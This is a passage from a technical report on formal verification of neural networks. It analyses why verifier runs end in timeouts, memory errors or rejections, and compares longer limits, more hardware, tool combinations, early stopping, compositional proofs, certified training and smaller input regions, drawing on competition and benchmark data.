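| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 0 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 58 | 0 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 0 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 106 | 3 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 | 0 |
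| Total | 793 | 225 | 2,704 | 1,059 | 1,361 | 1,154 |

Of the 6,278 inconclusive runs, 43% are labelled "timeout", 17% ran out of memory, 22% ended in "unknown" and 18% in an error. However, Manino and colleagues report that more than half of the inconclusive runs ended close to the 900-second limit, and they attribute these to timeouts. Part of the difference arises because CBMC reports timeouts as errors. But even if all 340 of its errors were timeouts, the timeout share would be only 48%, so some other runs that timed out must also have a different label.

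Almost a third of the inconclusive runs ended within the first few seconds. The team interprets these as rejections, and several logs support this. 2LS stops with "unknown" when it finds a mathematical function it lists as unsupported, such as exp or tanh. But only 180 of the 912 programs call such functions, so that rule probably doesn't explain all 894 of its "unknown" results. CPAChecker reports an error at a call to a routine that fills a block of memory, and the error message includes the setting that would enable it. UAutomizer sometimes reports the reason for an "unknown", such as its approximation of tanh on a particular line. DIVINE's logs contain no explanation.

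Program size was the other obstacle. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the single-layer programs but less than 10% of the programs in every category of whole networks. Of the 296 reinforcement-learning programs, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

The team also tried to remove one cause of rejection by adding C implementations of the missing mathematical functions. With the MUSL library, CPAChecker's errors fell from 318 to 193. Timeouts rose by 100, incorrect verdicts by 17 and correct verdicts by 9, while out-of-memory runs fell by one.

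## Which inconclusive results more computing would settle

"More computing" can mean a longer time limit for the same run, more memory or parallel hardware, or a method that needs more computation, such as a tighter relaxation or 64-bit arithmetic. The reason a run was inconclusive determines which of these can help.

| Cause | Longer limit | More memory or parallel hardware | Costlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
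| Loose bound in a one-pass tool | No: the tool has already finished | No: it would get the same bound sooner | Sometimes: a tighter relaxation or splitting can make the bound positive |
| Search reaches the time limit | Yes, in principle: a complete search on a ReLU network ends eventually, if memory lasts | Sometimes: the tool gets through more of the same tree | Sometimes: the tree shrinks, but each bound takes longer |
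| Open subproblems fill the memory | No: the run ends before the limit | Sometimes: the run continues, perhaps only to the time limit | Sometimes: a smaller tree may fit |
| First bounds fill the memory | No: the search never starts | Sometimes: the search can start, but may not finish | Sometimes: the tool can bound the network in parts |
| Unsupported operator or specification | No: the tool lacks a rule | No: the tool still lacks a rule | No, unless the new method includes the rule |
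| Operator the tool can bound but not split | No: the tool has nothing left to split | No: the tool has nothing left to split | Sometimes: a tighter bound may make the split unnecessary |
| Margin close to the rounding error | No: the error remains in every subproblem | No: the arithmetic is the same | Sometimes: 64-bit numbers can settle the sign for the real-valued function |

The only "yes" in the table has little practical value when the search tree is large. The search on 60 cancelling pairs, for example, would take tens of thousands of years to finish.

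### What a longer limit adds

Competition runs are short. In VNN-COMP 2025, the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, so each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances had a limit of 116 seconds. Each team chose one of three cloud machines. One had 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. The other two had fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of GPU memory.

Kaulen and colleagues list main-track results for 2,699 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of them (95%), NeuralSAT 2,437 (90%) and PyRAT 2,092 (78%). NeuralSAT's count includes its 12 false proofs on SoundnessBench.

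α,β-CROWN's 124 unsolved instances all involved image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from a benchmark by the CORA team, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom. The CORA team sets short limits on purpose, to encourage fast verification, so a longer limit might solve some of those 27. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances had 100 seconds each, and their authors had already removed most of the images that plain CROWN could prove.

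The July 2026 competition had the same six-hour rule, although two benchmarks exceeded it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits in its main track total 132.2 hours for 3,373 instances, an average of 141 seconds each.

König provides more direct evidence of what a longer time limit would add. The GPU tools in that comparison had 3,600 seconds per instance. König also reported their results with a limit 46.9 times shorter, about 77 seconds, to compare them with cheaper CPU tools at equal cost. The table shows how many of each dataset's 2,500 ReLU instances the tools solved. Like α,β-CROWN, BaDNB and MN-BaB are branch-and-bound verifiers.

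| Tool and dataset | Solved with 77 s | Solved with 3,600 s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, MNIST | 2,245 | 2,247 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 | 1,819 | 1,828 | 9 |
| MN-BaB, MNIST | 2,083 | 2,103 | 20 |
| MN-BaB, CIFAR-10 | 1,622 | 1,639 | 17 |
| BaDNB, MNIST | 1,171 | 1,188 | 17 |
| BaDNB, CIFAR-10 | 2,217 | 2,332 | 115 |

Raising the time limit 47-fold increased the total solved from 11,157 to 11,337 (1.6%), and most of the increase came from BaDNB's CIFAR-10 runs. Exponential search trees would produce this pattern because their sizes vary by many orders of magnitude, so a tree too large to search in 77 seconds is often far too large to search in an hour. Some of the unsolved instances ended in errors, which a longer time limit would not fix.

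Slower tools can benefit more from a longer time limit. BaBSB, an older branch-and-bound tool that ran on a single processor core, solved only 358 of the MNIST instances. König's averages count every unsolved instance as 3,600 seconds. Without those, the estimated time per solved instance is about 1,700 seconds for BaBSB and about 50 for VeriNet, the CPU tool that solved the most. With half the time, BaBSB would probably have left many of those 358 instances unsolved.

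In a later experiment, König gave each instance 600 seconds on a much faster GPU. The same subtraction shows how α,β-CROWN used its time, assuming that every unsolved run lasted the full ten minutes:

| Benchmark | Solved | Average time per solved instance | Share of GPU time spent on unsolved instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 network | 868 of 960 | 67 s | 49% |
| Oval21 | 210 of 500 | 37 s | 96% |
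| CIFAR-100 | 361 of 500 | 16 s | 94% |
| TinyImageNet | 421 of 500 | 13 s | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 251 of 500 | 5 s | 99% |

These averages also limit how many instances can have been solved late in the run. The 361 solved CIFAR-100 instances took about 5,600 seconds in total, so at most 18 of them can have taken more than 300 seconds. The maximum is four for the vision transformer and 193 for the small MNIST network, where late solutions may have been much more common.

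α,β-CROWN solved 84% of the TinyImageNet instances in this experiment and 87.5% in the 2025 competition, where it had a sixth of the time and a slower GPU. The two sets used different images, and the competition entry included that year's improvements to splitting, so this is only a rough comparison. It does suggest that six times the time on a faster GPU gave no clear advantage.

A long time limit can still be worthwhile for a single important instance if the log shows steady progress. The quadrotor stability proofs described earlier took between 22 and 58 hours.

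### More memory and faster hardware

Adding memory can turn a memory error into a timeout. In König's main comparison, each CPU tool had 3 GB, and nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of the 2,500 MNIST instances. With 30 GB, it had no memory errors but timed out on 667 instances, so the extra memory led to verdicts on only 79 more.

Even that gain may not be entirely due to memory. VeriNet solved 54 more instances in the same test, although it had previously run out of memory on only four. Either the extra memory also made VeriNet faster, or something else changed between the two sets of runs, such as the load on the machines.

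Faster or parallel hardware has much the same effect as a longer time limit. If a second GPU doubles the number of subproblems a tool can bound per second, the tool gets as far in one hour as it previously did in two. The results for longer limits therefore suggest that a faster machine would help most of these GPU tools only a little. Hardware helps more when it lets a tool start a search that would not otherwise fit in memory.

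Neither kind of upgrade helps when a verifier rejects a network. VeriNet failed to solve 1,659 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances with ReLU networks. Only 59 of these timed out, 200 ran out of memory, and 1,400 ended in other errors, mostly undefined or related to the structure of the network. König ran the CPU tools through a common interface, and suggests that running them directly might avoid some of these errors.

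### When another tool succeeds

If one tool times out on an instance and another solves it with the same time limit and machine, the second tool has something the first lacks, such as a tighter bound, a better splitting rule or support for an operator. The instance can therefore be solved without a larger machine. Faster hardware might eventually let the first tool solve it too, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster the hardware would have to be.

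In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all ran on the same type of machine. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances and CORA proved none. On nn4sys, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances and NeuralSAT solved 120.

Faster machines helped verifiers make progress on ACAS Xu, but much of that progress came from better methods for bounding and splitting. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all solved every instance within 116 seconds, and nnenum did so without a GPU.

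König tested whether a second tool is a better use of time than a longer run of the first. Each single tool had 3,600 seconds of processor time per instance, and each pair had 1,800 seconds per tool:

| Dataset | First tool alone | Second tool alone | Both, with half the time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VeriNet: 1,799 | nnenum: 1,754 | 1,817 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify: 915 | VeriNet: 841 | 963 |

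The pair solved 18 more MNIST instances and 48 more CIFAR-10 instances than the better single tool, for the same maximum processor time. The MNIST gain is only 1%, but it shows that adding half an hour of nnenum to VeriNet's first half-hour solved more instances than giving VeriNet a second half-hour.

A tool that solves few instances overall can still be useful as a second choice. BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST instances of the five CPU tools, but it solved 23 that none of the others did. VeriNet solved the most, including 16 that the others missed. The best choice also depends on the size of the allowed change. Marabou did poorly on small changes but was competitive on large ones. Across nine sizes, it solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool solved, almost twice as many as VeriNet.

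Some of these differences come from what the tools accept as input rather than how well they search. Neurify failed on many MNIST instances because it requires input arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the networks it couldn't solve used three-dimensional arrays. Running a second tool helps in such cases too, but its success doesn't show that the first tool's bounds were loose.

Combining tools had a smaller advantage in the results of the 2022 competition, which König also analysed. α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet all used GPUs there, and dropping either MN-BaB or VeriNet from the group would not have lost any solved instances. However, Marabou, running on CPUs, solved 36 instances with convolutional or residual networks that no other tool solved. König attributes the smaller advantage mainly to the narrower range of networks, since the competition used 17 for this kind of task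 and König's comparison used 79. Developers had also tuned their tools for the competition, whereas König used default settings.

These results suggest that a user with an ordinary timeout would do better to try a second tool, especially one that uses a different kind of bound, before extending the timeout.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

If most unsolved instances would remain unsolved with more time, a verifier could save a lot of computing by recognising them early. König built a predictor that checks a run every 10 seconds and stops it if the run looks certain to reach its 600-second limit.

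The predictor uses much of the information that a user would look for in a detailed log. Some of it is available before splitting starts:

- the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image
- the first lower bound and, where the tool computes one, an improved bound
- the lowest margin that the counterexample search found
- the number of unstable neurons

The number of subproblems, the share of them already proved, the current bounds, the depth of the tree and the time per GPU batch all change during the search.

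For each checkpoint, König trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. The training data came from instances that had run until they reached a verdict or the time limit. At each checkpoint, the forest estimates the probability that the run will time out. If the estimate exceeds 99%, the run stops and returns "unknown". Otherwise it continues for another 10 seconds. A wrong prediction can stop a run that would have reached a verdict, but it can't produce a false proof.

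König tested this on 11 benchmarks with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, the framework that contains BaDNB, except where a tool didn't support a benchmark. On average, the predictor identified 85% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances, counting only runs that had lasted more than 10 seconds. It cut running time by an average of 64%.

The overall loss was much smaller than 5% because most solvable instances finish before the first checkpoint. The three tools solved 13,348 instances without the predictor and lost 41 of them, or 0.3%, with it. For α,β-CROWN alone, total GPU time fell from 326 to 72 hours, and 18 of 5,785 solved instances were lost. The vision transformer benchmark took only 5% of its original time, with no solved instances lost.

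The predictor did worse when it had few examples to learn from. On the Conv Small benchmark, α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of 980 instances, which left only one example of a timeout. The predictor lost 10 solvable instances there and saved only about 15 minutes of GPU time. On another benchmark, it wrongly stopped about half of the VeriNet runs that would have succeeded late, but that was only eight instances.

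These savings come from a simulation on recorded runs. König trained the predictor on four fifths of the instances in each benchmark and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every instance had been in a test set. Someone with a new type of network would first have to complete a set of full runs, so the method makes most sense for large batches of similar instances.

A predicted timeout applies only to one tool with particular settings, on a particular machine and within a particular time limit. It doesn't indicate whether the property holds. The same tool might finish one second after the limit, and another tool might finish in five seconds. The prediction is most useful as a signal to stop and use the remaining time for a different method.

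### Proving a network in parts

In one such method, assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier cuts the network into consecutive parts and picks a set of values that may pass from one part to the next. It then proves that the first part produces only values in this set, and that the second part meets the specification for every value in it. Together, the two proofs show that the whole network meets the specification.

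Suppose the first half of a network computes a number h, which ranges from 0 to 2 over the allowed inputs, and the second half computes the margin 2.5 − h. If the verifier assumes that h lies in [0, 3], that range is easy to prove for the first half, but it allows the margin to fall to −0.5. If it assumes [0, 1.8], the second half is easy to prove, but the assumption is false because h can reach 2. If it assumes [0, 2.2], it can prove both halves, and the margin is at least 0.3.

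In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) automate the search for such assumptions. Their framework, CoVeNN, refines the assumptions step by step and passes each part of the network to an existing verifier. The main aim is to save memory, which they identify as one obstacle to verifying large networks. A verifier that works on one part at a time doesn't have to hold the bounds for the entire network.

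In tests on seven networks with 140 specifications in total, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. The other verifiers can therefore have proved no more than about 20, so the test concentrated on problems that were very hard for them. The gain would probably be much smaller on networks that already fit in memory.

The final claim covers the original network and all allowed inputs, as it would in an ordinary proof. A failed part is harder to interpret. If the second half breaks the specification at h = 2.1, that isn't a counterexample for the whole network, because the first half never produces that value. The verifier then has to tighten the assumption or look for an actual input that breaks the specification.

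### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers who can still change the network can also use certified training. It includes bounds from a relaxation in the training objective, so the network learns weights that keep its worst-case bound high. This kind of training narrowed the gap in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

Certified training doesn't remove timeouts altogether. For a 2026 competition benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent certified training methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the results. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the network's highest possible robust accuracy, which assumes that every timed-out property holds.

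| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
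| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and these used about 35 days of machine time. The timeouts make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The narrower one has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one would be ahead if most of its timed-out properties held.

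The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger input change had fewer timeouts, although a larger input region usually makes an instance harder. Training for a larger change probably makes a network's behaviour easier to bound. It also lowers accuracy. These networks classify about 57% of unmodified images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for the smaller change.

Retraining produces a different network, and a proof about the new network doesn't apply to the old one. Retraining therefore can't give a user an answer about a network already in service. If the new network replaces the old one, the user also has to check that it still performs its task well enough.

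### Shrinking the input region

Using a smaller input region leaves the network unchanged and can make far fewer runs inconclusive, but the property being verified is weaker. König ran nnenum and VeriNet on the same 2,500 MNIST instances with two sizes of allowed input change. At 0.012, 1,447 of the 5,000 runs were inconclusive, compared with 2,971 of 5,000 at 0.2.

A user can look for the largest region that the tool can still prove robust. Suppose it proves a CIFAR-10 image robust to changes of 1/255 but returns "unknown" for 2/255. The user can try 1.5/255 and keep halving the gap, moving up after each proof and down after each failure. Five runs narrow the gap to about 0.03/255. If the tool finds a counterexample at some larger size, that size is an upper limit on the safe change, and only the sizes between it and the largest proved size remain undecided.

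A proof for changes of up to 1.5/255 does not cover larger ones. To prove the original claim, the user would have to split the original region into smaller ones and prove the claim for each. For a network with five inputs, these proofs could run in parallel on separate machines. An image has far too many inputs to split the region this way, so the proof for the smaller change may be the strongest result available.
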